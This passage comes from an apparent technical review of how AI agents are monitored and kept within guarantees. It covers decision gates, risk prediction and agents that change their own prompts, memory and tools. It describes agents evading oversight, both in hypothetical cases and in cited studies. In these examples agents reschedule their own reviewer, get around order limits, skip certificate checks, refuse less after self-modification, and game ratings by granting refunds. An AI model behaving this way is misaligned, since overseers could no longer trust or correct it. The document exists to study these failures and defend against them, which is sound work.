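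A single monitor could run before every action and check the doctor's authority, the current records and the action's likely effect, so the checks do not necessarily need three separate components. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a monitor contains three layers with hidden boundaries. Under that definition, no single-layer system could be a counterexample, so their result is more about when checks run than how many components perform them. They also say they do not claim that single-layer certification is impossible under every definition, although their abstract calls it "categorically insufficient".

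One of their premises is doubtful for office work. They require the authorisation check to finish before the system observes the world, because physical actions are often irreversible. Irreversibility justifies checking before the system acts, but not before it observes. Whether a policy permits a medication order, for example, often depends on the patient's record, so the system may need to read the record before the check can finish.

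Separate layers have a practical advantage because an assessor can measure each one's failure rate and find out which one failed. The paper reports no experiment on whether separating the layers makes agents safer. It cites a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but acknowledges that this result is consistent with its argument without proving it.

### Gates that a good score cannot outweigh

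A monitor that checks several conditions needs a rule for combining the results. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a *Runtime Assurance Contract*, which specifies how evidence changes what an agent may do during a task. The contract contains mandatory gates that each return pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every applicable gate passes. Unknown has the same effect as fail, so if the allergy database doesn't respond, the agent may not send the order.

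Zabolotnii uses a medication order as an example. Applied to the anticoagulant, his rules would work like this:

1. The medication list is out of date, so the context gate fails. The agent refreshes the list and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
2. The supervision gate requires a qualified clinician who can answer before the deadline. The order goes to a doctor.
3. The doctor approves it. The approval applies only to the versions of the order, the records, the rules and the software that the doctor reviewed.
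4. If a nurse adds an allergy before the order goes out, the approval lapses and the doctor must review the order again. If nothing changes, the approval stands even after the doctor goes off duty.

If no clinician can answer in time, the system defers or stops the order and never approves it automatically. This patient could miss a dose as a result. Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocking by default can cause harm by delaying care, and says that somebody must be responsible for the fallback.

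A common alternative adds up weighted risk signals and refuses the action when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the clinic gives a weight of 0.5 to an excessive dose, 0.3 to an outdated medication list and 0.2 to a missing review, with a threshold of 0.4:

| What is wrong | Risk score | Score rule | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive dose | 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Outdated list | 0.3 | Allow | Refuse |
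| Missing review | 0.2 | Allow | Refuse |
| Outdated list and missing review | 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse |

The score rule lets the outdated list through because the dose and the review are in order. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make any single failure cause a refusal. Zabolotnii proves this more generally for yes-or-no signals that have positive weights and each sometimes occur alone. The score rule then makes the same decisions as a rule that refuses on any single failure if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, at which point the weights no longer affect the decision.

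Some published advice on this is wrong. In one vendor's introductory example, a message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password scores 0.38, which is below the threshold of 0.6.

### What the gates caught and missed

Zabolotnii compared the score rule and the gates on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half were harmless, 63 called for a block, and 24 called for human review. With the vendor's example weights and threshold, the score rule admitted 56 of the 63 cases that called for a block and all 24 that called for review. The gates admitted none of the 63. They missed 7 of the 24 at first, and none after he improved the detectors using the same cases.

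Once he had tuned the score rule in hindsight, it matched the gates, including the same two false refusals. The vendor's settings therefore caused the 56 failures, not addition itself. Gates still have a practical advantage because nobody can weaken them by choosing a poor threshold.

A harder test used 124 cases written by another company's model, which saw the policy and a description of the gates but not the code. Of these, 79 were violations, and both rules admitted the same 35. Two of the 35 were faults in the test setup, and 17 fell outside what the detectors were supposed to catch, such as placeholder passwords. That leaves 16 misses among 62 cases, or 26%, including passwords inside connection addresses and unfamiliar ways of switching off a project's tests. No decision rule, whether it uses gates or scores, can stop a problem that no detector reports, such as an order for the wrong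 patient when the clinic has no check for that.

A further test used 18 hand-written sequences of events to examine approvals that lapse. The full contract gave the intended outcome in all 18, while a version that kept old approvals after changes did so in 13. But in another test, a separately written program with the same features matched the contract on all 72 proposed actions, so remembering versions and reviews seems to matter more than this particular design. All the cases were synthetic, and none of the tests measured how long refusals would keep real people waiting.

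### Predicting a violation

Some violations develop while the agent is doing nothing wrong. An order that waits for a doctor breaks no rule until the pharmacy closes, and by then a gate cannot help. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that estimates the risk in advance:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
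2. The system records many runs and counts how often each state leads to each other state. The counts give a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one.
3. During a new run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onward.
4. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, the monitor warns the agent, steers it or halts it.

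In an invented example for the clinic, records show that a doctor answers a waiting request in any ten-minute period with probability 0.3. With $n$ periods left, the chance of an answer in time is $1 - 0.7^n$. At 16:50, seven periods remain before the pharmacy closes, and the chance is about 92%. At 17:00, six remain, and it falls to 88%. A monitor with a threshold of 90% would raise the alarm at 17:00, when the staff still have an hour to find another doctor.

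Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, where a mixture of neural networks and hand-written code controlled the car. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds and was under one second in three scenarios. The vehicle in the earlier braking example needs two seconds to stop, so warnings that short would often be useless. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lengthened the longest average warning to 38.66 seconds, but one scenario still averaged only 0.77 seconds. A higher threshold also makes needless interventions more likely. The paper reports no false alarms at 0.3.

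In tests of language-model agents on simulated household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. The strictest intervention, halting the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. The warning is only advice, so unlike a Simplex override it can't guarantee anything about the agent's next action.

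With enough recorded runs, the method can bound the error in its predictions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 runs per driving scenario, which they say is far too few for that guarantee. The Markov chain is also not updated after the agent enters service. Suppose the clinic's agent writes itself a note to page doctors less often, and the chance of an answer in ten minutes falls from 30% to 10%. At 17:00 the monitor would still calculate an 88% chance of an answer before closing time, although the true chance would be 47%.

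## What fails when an agent changes itself

When the clinic's agent writes itself a note to page doctors less often, the monitor's forecast becomes wrong even though nobody has changed the monitor. The model's weights and the version number in the assurance case also stay the same. Whether a guarantee still holds after such a change depends on its assumptions about what stays fixed and on what counts as a change.

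### When a record becomes a modification

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving if a signal of success steers its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides when and what to change. An agent that writes lessons from its failures qualifies, but one that saves every conversation to an archive does not, because no signal of success selects what it keeps.

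The clinic's agent is only accumulating records if it files a copy of every order, but it has a feedback loop if it also checks which orders the doctors corrected and rewrites its notes to get fewer corrections. The loop is more dangerous because it keeps any note that reduces corrections, whether the note makes the orders better or makes the mistakes harder to spot.

Plain accumulation can still change behaviour, though, if the agent reads the archive before it writes an order. Whether old test results still apply depends on whether the change lasts and affects later work, so the broad sense of self-modification covers both cases.

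Surveys of self-changing agents disagree about whether to include systems that need human approval. Lin and colleagues exclude systems in which a person approves each step. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) also requires that nobody intervene once the agent has started, while *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows for human approval. Approval may keep out bad changes, but it doesn't make earlier test results apply to the changed agent. If the managers approve a new note, their 300 simulated consultations still tested an agent without it.

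### Four changes at the clinic

An agent that changes its own prompt breaks the assumption that the system people assessed is the one running. Suppose its prompt tells it to ask a doctor whenever two records disagree. Doctors complain about the interruptions, so the agent changes this to "ask when the disagreement is important". The agent now decides for itself which disagreements to ask about, but the managers assessed an agent that always asked.

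A bad instruction can also persist after its cause is gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which one agent rewrote another. Some of the practice tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects, so the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions of the rewritten agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of practice on clean tasks.

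An agent's memory can break the assumption that evidence stays valid until people change something. Suppose an agent records that one doctor always approves its dose changes, and from then on sends her shorter explanations. She is now less likely to notice an error. The clinic's evidence that doctors catch mistakes comes from weeks when they saw full explanations, so it no longer applies to her.

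*Tools.* The clinic's rules allow up to a 30-day supply per order. Patients keep asking for more, so the agent writes a tool that sends three 30-day orders at once. The policy engine checks each order separately and allows all three. The people who wrote the rules did not foresee a tool that combines orders, which breaks the assumption that they know in advance which actions the system can take.

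Suppose a second model reviews each pharmacy order before an agent submits it. After a month in which the reviewer changed very little, the agent moves the review to the end of the day, when the pharmacy has already filled the orders. This breaks the assumption that the system cannot alter how it is monitored, because the review was a step in a workflow that the agent could edit.

Lin and colleagues call the general form of this last problem *optimizer-optimizee collapse*. If a safety check is in the part of the system the agent is trying to improve, the agent may change the check too. They conclude that a defence has no fixed component to rely on when the agent is self-evolving. That is true if the agent can edit everything, but a clinic can run its policy engine on a separate machine under an account the agent cannot use. Their finding that 17 of 25 areas of attack lack an effective defence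 is a judgement based on a literature review, not a measurement.

### Guarantees that survive and guarantees that expire

Some guarantees hold whatever the agent does, because something outside the agent enforces them. Let $E(v)$ be all the effects that version $v$ of the agent can have on the world, and $P$ the effects that the rules permit. An *enforced guarantee* then has the form

$$E(v) \subseteq P \quad \text{for every version } v.$$

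Other guarantees rest on how the agent behaved in tests. A *measured guarantee* has a form such as

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous order} \mid v_0) < 0.01,$$

where $v_0$ is the version that people tested. When the agent writes a note, $v_0$ becomes $v_1$. The enforced guarantee already covers $v_1$, whereas the measured one applies only to $v_0$ and expires. The rover in the Neural Simplex experiment had one of each, a lasting protection against collisions and an arrival rate that needed a new measurement after each batch of updates.

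An enforced guarantee survives a changed prompt or memory as long as every effect still passes the action boundary and the trusted base stays out of the agent's reach. Writing to memory is itself an effect, and designers can easily forget to check it. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework designed around self-modification. They report that all 40 persisted through the agent's own update process, and that the framework's security scanner blocked only one in 40. The two figures can hardly come from the same runs, but on either one the scanner gave almost no protection against the agent's changes to itself.

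Even a perfectly enforced guarantee doesn't cover harm that the rules permit. If the agent's notes lead it to choose the wrong drug at a permitted dose, the order goes through. Real gates also miss some of the orders they should stop, so if a note makes the agent propose dangerous orders more often, more of them get through. The clinic therefore still needs to know how its agent behaves, and that knowledge goes out of date as the agent changes itself.

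### How a new tool weakens an enforced guarantee

After the agent writes its 90-day tool, no single order exceeds 30 days, so the formula still holds. But the clinic wanted no patient to have more than 30 days' supply at home, and the limit on single orders no longer ensures this. $P$ therefore no longer describes what the clinic meant. A rule about each patient's total supply would still have worked, because it doesn't depend on how the agent splits up the orders.

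A tool can also give the gate false data. Suppose the dosing script reads a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms. The child weighs 20 kilograms, so the script recommends 2.2 times the right dose. If the dose monitor takes the weight from the same script, it will approve the order. If a tool reaches the pharmacy by a route that the gate doesn't cover, $E(v)$ is no longer inside $P$. Pu and colleagues note more generally that restrictions tested while an agent could edit certain parts may fail once it gains a new tool.

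*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents handle tools they have written. The paper calls self-modification that leads to unintended harm *misevolution*. Each of its 25 test cases had two tasks. One was harmless and invited the agent to write a reusable tool, for example to unpack an archive. The other called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as unpacking an archive containing a file path that points into the system's own folders.

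Across eight models, agents handled the riskier task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In 34.5% of cases the tool was flawed, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. The study did not compare these agents with ones that wrote fresh code for the same task, so it doesn't establish that reuse makes agents less safe. But the result does mean that a tool's success on one job is poor evidence that it is safe for the next. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now superseded.

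A second experiment tested whether agents would accept malicious tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of them. But the researchers had instructed the agents to rely mainly on each project's description rather than its code. When they asked the same model to assess safety before packaging, it refused 69%. The low refusal rate was therefore largely a result of the instructions, although the model still accepted almost a third of the samples when asked to assess safety.

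### Harmless experience and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's notes from harmless work can make it less safe. The agents used seven models whose weights stayed fixed, and gathered experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. They then received harmful requests, and the study measured the *attack success rate*, the share of these requests that led to unsafe behaviour.

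In one version of the experiment, the agents used a fixed store of workflows taken from earlier runs. The attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. In another version, the agents added lessons to their memories as they worked and retrieved the three most relevant ones at each step. The table gives those results for BrowserART, a set of harmful requests to agents that use a web browser. For the last column, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount:

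| Model | Before gathering experience | After gathering experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The last column suggests that prompt length was not the main cause of the worse performance, although longer prompts can have that effect. The control isn't perfect, because the added text was of a different kind and in a different part of the prompt. Lessons from irrelevant tasks would have been a closer comparison.

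Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the agent had learned from its lessons how to carry out a task but not when to stop. For example, knowing how to light a flame is useful in one household task and dangerous in another. The agents became less safe when they retrieved more of these harmless lessons at once.

Some of the increase came from agents becoming more competent rather than less cautious. On the household tasks, the researchers attributed 38.9% of Claude's new failures, and 26.5% of GPT-4o's, mainly to better formatting. Those agents had previously failed to complete the harmful request because their output was malformed, and they learned the right format from experience. The distinction makes little difference to an assurance case, since an agent that was safe only because it was incompetent becomes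 dangerous when it improves.

The rates rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In a further test, adding records of refusing harmful requests to the agents' memories largely prevented the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. At the clinic, the equivalent would be an agent that turns down legitimate prescriptions.

All seven models have now been superseded, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Claude was the safest of the five models in the table throughout, and its rate rose by the fewest percentage points. But its relative increase was 29%, close to that of the others, so starting with a safer model did not prevent the effect.

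### Before and after self-modification

The experiments by Shao and colleagues covered memory and workflows as well as tools, and they also tested systems that retrain their own weights. SEAgent and SE-Agent, despite their names, are unrelated systems:

| What changed | System and model | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
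| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Requests for malicious software refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Requests for malicious software refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Requests for malicious software refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

SEAgent operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks that become harder as it improves. The researchers tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. Before training, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training, it followed those instructions and clicked on the sites. Its unsafe completion rate on phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. On tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, the rate fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

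The overall rise does not depend much on how the ten categories are weighted, since their plain average goes from 39.5% to 53.3%. The comparison is rough, however. The phishing figures fit 2 cases out of 11 before training and either 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14 afterwards, so the two versions were probably not scored on the same cases. More importantly for the clinic, SEAgent changed its weights, which a frozen model cannot do, so this result is no evidence about the effect of notes. The model was also small, with seven billion parameters, and others have since overtaken it.

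The SE-Agent result is closer to the clinic's situation because the agent's memory changed between tests, although its prompt changed too. The agent spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems and kept the strategies it learned. It then refused 87 of 160 requests for malicious software (54.4%), down from 159 before the three rounds. The new prompt told the agent to use its memories to help complete the task, which may itself have discouraged refusals. When the researchers described the memories as being for reference only, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%. The wording around a memory therefore seems to account for part of the drop in refusals.

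AFlow searched for a better way to organise a coding agent's work, testing on ordinary programming problems. It settled on writing three separate answers and choosing among them. The choosing step tended to pick the most detailed answer, and a refusal has little detail. If each answer were independently a refusal 36.3% of the time, all three would be refusals only $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The answers were not really independent, since one model wrote all three, but the calculation still explains how a sensible change that looks safe could remove most refusals without making any single answer less cautious.

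A more recent benchmark, *SEABench* (2026), compares agents before and after they modify themselves, with 80 tests for each combination of model and modified part. The modified agents completed more tasks in all combinations but one, but also had more safety failures. This is good evidence that higher task scores can hide a loss of safety. It does not show how often agents become less safe in ordinary use, because the benchmark looks for such failures by putting agents under pressure from users and their surroundings.

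### The cost of testing every version

Expiring evidence can be collected again, but frequent changes mean many repeated tests. If the clinic's agent makes 20 lasting changes a week and the clinic repeats its 300 simulated consultations after each one, it needs $20 \times 300 = 6{,}000$ runs a week, or 312,000 a year. These runs would only maintain the original claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 600,000 runs a week.

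The 6,000 runs would take 300 hours at three minutes each, so two computers working day and night could finish them within the week. Having people check the results would be harder. A pharmacist who spent one minute on each simulated order would need 100 hours a week. Another model could check the orders, but the clinic would then need evidence that this model was reliable.

Repeated testing also makes lucky passes more likely. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. If the agent produced 20 such versions in a week, the chance that at least one would pass is

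$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{20} \approx 63\%.$$

A feedback loop that keeps any version that passes a test can keep one that passed by chance. The 95% confidence level of each test does not apply to the best version selected from many attempts.

The clinic could save effort by testing once a week, after all 20 changes, which takes 300 runs. But then either the changes wait until the test or the agent works with untested changes for up to a week. Shao and colleagues found that behaviour can worsen abruptly. They ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. It was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

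This setup may have encouraged bad behaviour more than a real workplace would. The rating prompt printed in the paper tells a simulated customer to give high scores only to an agent that lies about a product. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that safety will decline slowly enough for a weekly test to catch it.

### When a few targeted tests might be enough

Retesting everything after every note seems excessive. After a note that one doctor prefers once-daily dosing, it might be enough to retest the agent on 30 consultations about how often patients take their medicine, which would cut the weekly total from 6,000 runs to 600. Similarly, when engineers change one component of an aircraft, they repeat only the tests relevant to it.

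This reply assumes that someone can tell which behaviours a change affects and which it doesn't. An aircraft's design documents help to trace how one part affects another. A language model processes its notes together with everything else in its context, and no document lists which decisions a given note will influence. SE-Agent's notes concerned ordinary software problems, and a tester who looked only at such problems would have missed that the agent refused malicious requests less often.

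Pu and colleagues cite a study in which edits to a shared prompt or workspace interfered with an agent's performance on earlier or unseen tasks. A memory system that retrieves notes only for similar tasks contained changes better, but it still had trouble when two similar requests needed conflicting procedures. They also cite work on compact test suites for a coding agent. The suites rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests, and wrongly rejected 4% of those that did not. At that rate, if ten of the clinic's 20 weekly changes altered the agent's behaviour, about four would get past such a suite, and nobody would know which of them, if any, were improvements.

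Targeted testing is easier to justify when the harness limits where a change can act. Suppose the harness shows the model the note about once-daily dosing only when that doctor's patients are involved. The clinic then doesn't have to predict whether the note will affect other patients' orders, because the harness keeps it out of the model's input for those orders. An edit to the standing instructions could affect any order, because the model reads them every time.

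Targeted tests can also miss failures caused by interactions between changes, and twenty changes form 190 pairs that could interact. For example, an agent might have a script that calculates each dose of a medicine for patients who take it twice a day, and a note that one doctor prefers once-daily dosing. Each change passes its own tests. But when the agent uses both for the same patient, it prescribes the script's dose once a day, and the patient receives half the medicine she needs.

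## Deciding which self-made changes may persist

An agent that keeps everything it writes will eventually keep two things that conflict, like the clinic's dosing script and its note about once-daily doses. With an admission gate, the agent still writes notes, rules and scripts, but it no longer decides which ones persist.

The simplest kind of gate restricts what the agent can propose. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes an investment system that uses several language-model agents and revises its own instructions. Each proposed revision must follow a fixed format and cite the graded record of past decisions. Ordinary code then applies or rejects the proposal, logs the outcome and can undo a change in one step. No proposal can change the system's arithmetic or its blocking rules, because the format has no way to refer to them.

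At the clinic, a proposal might have one field for a doctor's name and another for a dosing frequency chosen from a list. The agent could then record that a doctor prefers once-daily dosing, but it could not propose a higher dose limit. This format would be more dependable than the program for sorting free-text notes that a predetermined change control plan would need. But evidence from the agent's work would still be needed to show whether the changes the format allows are improvements.

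### From a failure to a tested rule

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, collect this evidence by rerunning old tasks. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent changes itself only by writing rules for its own behaviour. The process has four stages:

1. *Detect.* An evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 as it works. The harness raises an alert if ten scores pass without a meaningful gain while the best is still below 0.5, or if a score falls more than 0.15 below the best so far. It saves the session as a test case only if a tool call or the outcome also scored badly.
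2. *Notice.* The harness records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation, where the agent can look it up.
3. *Heal.* The agent examines the failed session and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. The rule takes effect provisionally.
4. *Validate.* The harness replays up to three failed cases and up to two protected ones with the rule in force, then promotes the rule or retires it. A protected case is a saved session that scored well on at least one measure.

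Let $\Delta_j(s)$ be the change in measure $j$ when the harness replays session $s$. The rule passes if

$$\Delta_{\rm target}(s) \ge 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failed case } s,$$

$$\Delta_j(s) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every replayed case } s \text{ and every measure } j.$$

Suppose the clinic's agent keeps stalling on repeat prescriptions and proposes a rule to copy the details from the patient's last order. On a failed case, the rule raises the score for task completion from 0.42 to 0.50. On a protected case, however, the agent copies an outdated dose, and the score for correct tool arguments falls from 0.90 to 0.84. The gate rejects the rule because the loss of 0.06 is over the limit, and no gain elsewhere can offset it.

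A loss of 0.04 would have passed, but several such losses could not build up unnoticed on the same replayed case, because the harness always compares the new score with the one it recorded when it first saved the session. The drawback is that a new rule can get credit for an improvement that an earlier rule produced.

### Rules that help in one place and do damage in another

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without the harness in 16 paired runs. They used four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks involving everyday apps, a command line and customer service. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the harness promoted 1,244 of them.

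Of the 803 of these proposals decided by replay, 383 were rejected. Among the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had improved results on the failure that prompted them but measurably damaged something that used to work. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. They made up a third of the 631 rules that improved results on their original failure.

Some of that damage may be noise, because an agent doesn't do a task the same way twice. Five sessions scored on four measures give 20 comparisons. If each score had an independent 3% chance of dropping by 0.05 at random, a harmless rule would fail the test 46% of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays give the same verdict.

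Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, by 0.004 to 0.146. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the app tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701 in retail customer service. Gains in all 16 pairs would be very unlikely if the harness made no difference, but the pairs are not independent because they share tasks and a single random seed.

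The gate may not have caused the higher scores. The harness also alerts the agent to its failures and prompts it to write rules, and either could help without a gate. Separating these effects would require a version that keeps every rule immediately, which the researchers designed but did not run. The harness raised total spending by 72% and made the runs between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

### What the gate can miss

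Two protected cases are a small sample. If a rule harms 10% of the behaviour that the clinic wants to protect, two randomly chosen cases both miss the harm with probability $0.9^2 = 81\%$. Reducing that probability below 5% would take 29 cases. Fewer might be enough if they were chosen for their similarity to the new rule, but they would also miss effects in unexpected places.

Replaying the command-line tasks would have meant rebuilding the whole environment for every rule, so the harness monitored the next three sessions instead. This test is weaker and has no protected cases. If the harness has no record of how often a failure occurred before, it treats the failure as having occurred every time, and the rule passes if the failure is absent from at least one of the three sessions. A useless rule aimed at a failure that occurs half the time would pass 87.5% of the time. The harness retired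 no rules in the four command-line runs.

The measures cover reliability but not safety. A rule against asking doctors about conflicting records could raise every score, because the clinic's agent would finish more orders. The clinic could add its own measure, such as whether the agent asked when it should have, and the same test would then protect that behavior.

Tayebati and colleagues also assume a cooperative agent. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate or the saved cases, but their design does not defend against an agent that stores a rejected rule somewhere else. The gate also does not prevent harm during a trial, because the rule being tested already influences the agent. The clinic would therefore have to use simulated patients for trials.

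Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the app tasks, the harness raised the average score by 0.017 in the first quarter of the run but lowered it by 0.016 in the last quarter. Over the same period, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the agent may have had too many to attend to. A separate check, which replays all the saved cases under the current rules, missed the decline because it flags drops of at least 0.05 on single cases, and this loss was smaller and spread over many tasks.

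*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) gives an example of two updates that are each safe alone but together give Bob access to a bank account. One adds Bob to a group whose members may access stored accounts, and the other adds the bank account to the agent's memory. The Self-Healing Harness tests each new rule alongside the ones it has already kept. A similar test could catch this problem, but only if a replayed session involved Bob asking for the account.

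### When gains outweigh losses

The Self-Healing Harness rejects a rule for one loss of 0.05, however large the gain. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask instead how large a gain must be to outweigh the possible losses. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate, and let $L$ be the amount that better results on failed tasks add to its average score. Let $\delta$ be a limit on how much scores may change, on average, on the tasks that used to succeed. The overall average is then certain to rise if

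$$L > (1 - Z)\,\delta.$$

Suppose the clinic's agent fails on 20% of its tasks, and a new rule raises scores on those tasks by 0.3 on average. This adds $L = 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ to the overall score. If scores on the other 80% change by no more than 0.05 on average, they lower the overall score by at most $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, so it still rises by at least 0.02.

Testers have to estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks, so Cai and colleagues propose a rule that subtracts a margin for sampling error before it accepts a change. They prove an upper limit on the probability that the rule accepts a change whose true gain is smaller than the calculated gain. Guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes, provided the error probabilities of all the tests stay within a fixed total.

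That total matters for an agent that changes often. To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance in 10,000 changes to at most 5%, the clinic could allow each test a 0.0005% chance of error. Showing a failure rate below 1% at that level takes about 1,200 clean runs per change instead of 300. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) also works within a fixed error budget, using tests that remain valid whenever the tester stops. The evaluations are expensive, though, and Sengupta reports only one run of each.

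In this theory, a cautious gate can also stop progress. Suppose an agent has an average score of 0.97 and fails on 3% of tasks. With $\delta$ still at 0.05, the gate must allow for a loss of up to $0.97 \times 0.05 = 0.0485$, but the score can rise by only 0.03. The gate would reject every change, including harmless improvements. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that uses each candidate's measured losses instead of the worst case allowed. It can approve smaller gains, but these require more evidence. In the worst case, halving the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum average number of test runs.

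The condition's biggest weakness for safety is that it concerns an average. If children's prescriptions make up 5% of the tasks that used to succeed, the agent could start getting all of those prescriptions wrong and the average change would still be only 0.05. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter condition that protects any group above a chosen size, but checking it for groups as small as 5% could take about 20 times as many samples. Their main guarantee also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same whatever the agent does. That assumption would fail if doctors came to trust the agent and started giving it harder cases.

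In an experiment on data-science programming problems, agents attempted 288 changes to their own harness. When the researchers tested these changes on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet a target for improvement, depending on how the agents had generated them. The original validation had approved only two. Further runs confirmed that one of the rejected changes did improve performance on the separate tasks, so the validation had rejected a good change for lack of evidence.

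The experiment did not test the theory's main guarantee. The target required $L$ to be at least 0.05 but allowed an average change of 0.50 on tasks that used to succeed. Under the researchers' condition, these limits guarantee an overall gain only for an agent that fails more than 90% of the time.

### Proving rules and auditing tools

When the proposed change is to a machine-readable policy, a solver can check every case that the policy distinguishes, so there is no need to sample. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a language model draft policy updates from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and attacks that got through. The policy judges each tool call from a record whose fields have a limited set of values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A solver called Z3 searches for a counterexample:

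$$\exists\, r, v:\ \text{Domain}(r) \wedge \text{Policy}(r, v) \wedge \neg\,\text{Safe}(r, v).$$

This describes a possible record $r$ for which the policy returns a verdict $v$ that breaks a stated safety requirement.

Suppose someone proposes that the clinic's policy allow all repeat prescriptions for established patients, but a safety requirement forbids any order without an allergy check. The solver would find that the new policy allows a repeat prescription for an established patient with no allergy check, and the language model would then have to revise the update. Once the solver finds no more counterexamples, an administrator reviews the policy before it goes into service. A rule that only tightens the policy would not need this search to show that it permits nothing new.

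As with VeriGuard, a language model supplies some of the values while the agent works, and the proof doesn't cover the model's mistakes. The solver also can't find a danger that nobody has written a requirement for.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks with four models. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 3.1% and 11.1% without a defence to at most 0.7%. On the harder benchmark, Qwen3.6-flash completed as many ordinary tasks with ActGov as without it (66.7%), but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's completion rate fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro used a policy developed for the other benchmark, it completed only 10% of the tasks.

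This poor transfer would be a problem for an agent that keeps writing new tools. ActGov also freezes its policy before deployment, so it is a gate for updates to the rules. Zhang and colleagues have not used it to judge changes that an agent makes to itself after deployment.

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that adds to its defences during use. When EVOLVE encounters an unfamiliar risk, it writes a small program to detect that risk and, if possible, merges it with a similar older program. It runs the result in a sandbox, and then a language model audits it for ten common classes of software weakness. Only programs that pass can join the library.

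These safety tools often had security flaws. With DeepSeek as the underlying model, 44.78% of the tools for programming tasks had a weakness before the audit and 8.20% had one afterwards. With GPT-4o, the share for finance tasks fell from 15.89% to 1.87%. A language model also made these measurements, checking for the same ten classes of weakness as the audit, so they leave out any flaw that both the auditor and the judge missed.

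A tool can also be free of these weaknesses and still fail to detect danger. Merging rewrites an existing tool, so it could remove a check that used to work. Replaying old cases, as the Self-Healing Harness does, would be one way to find out.

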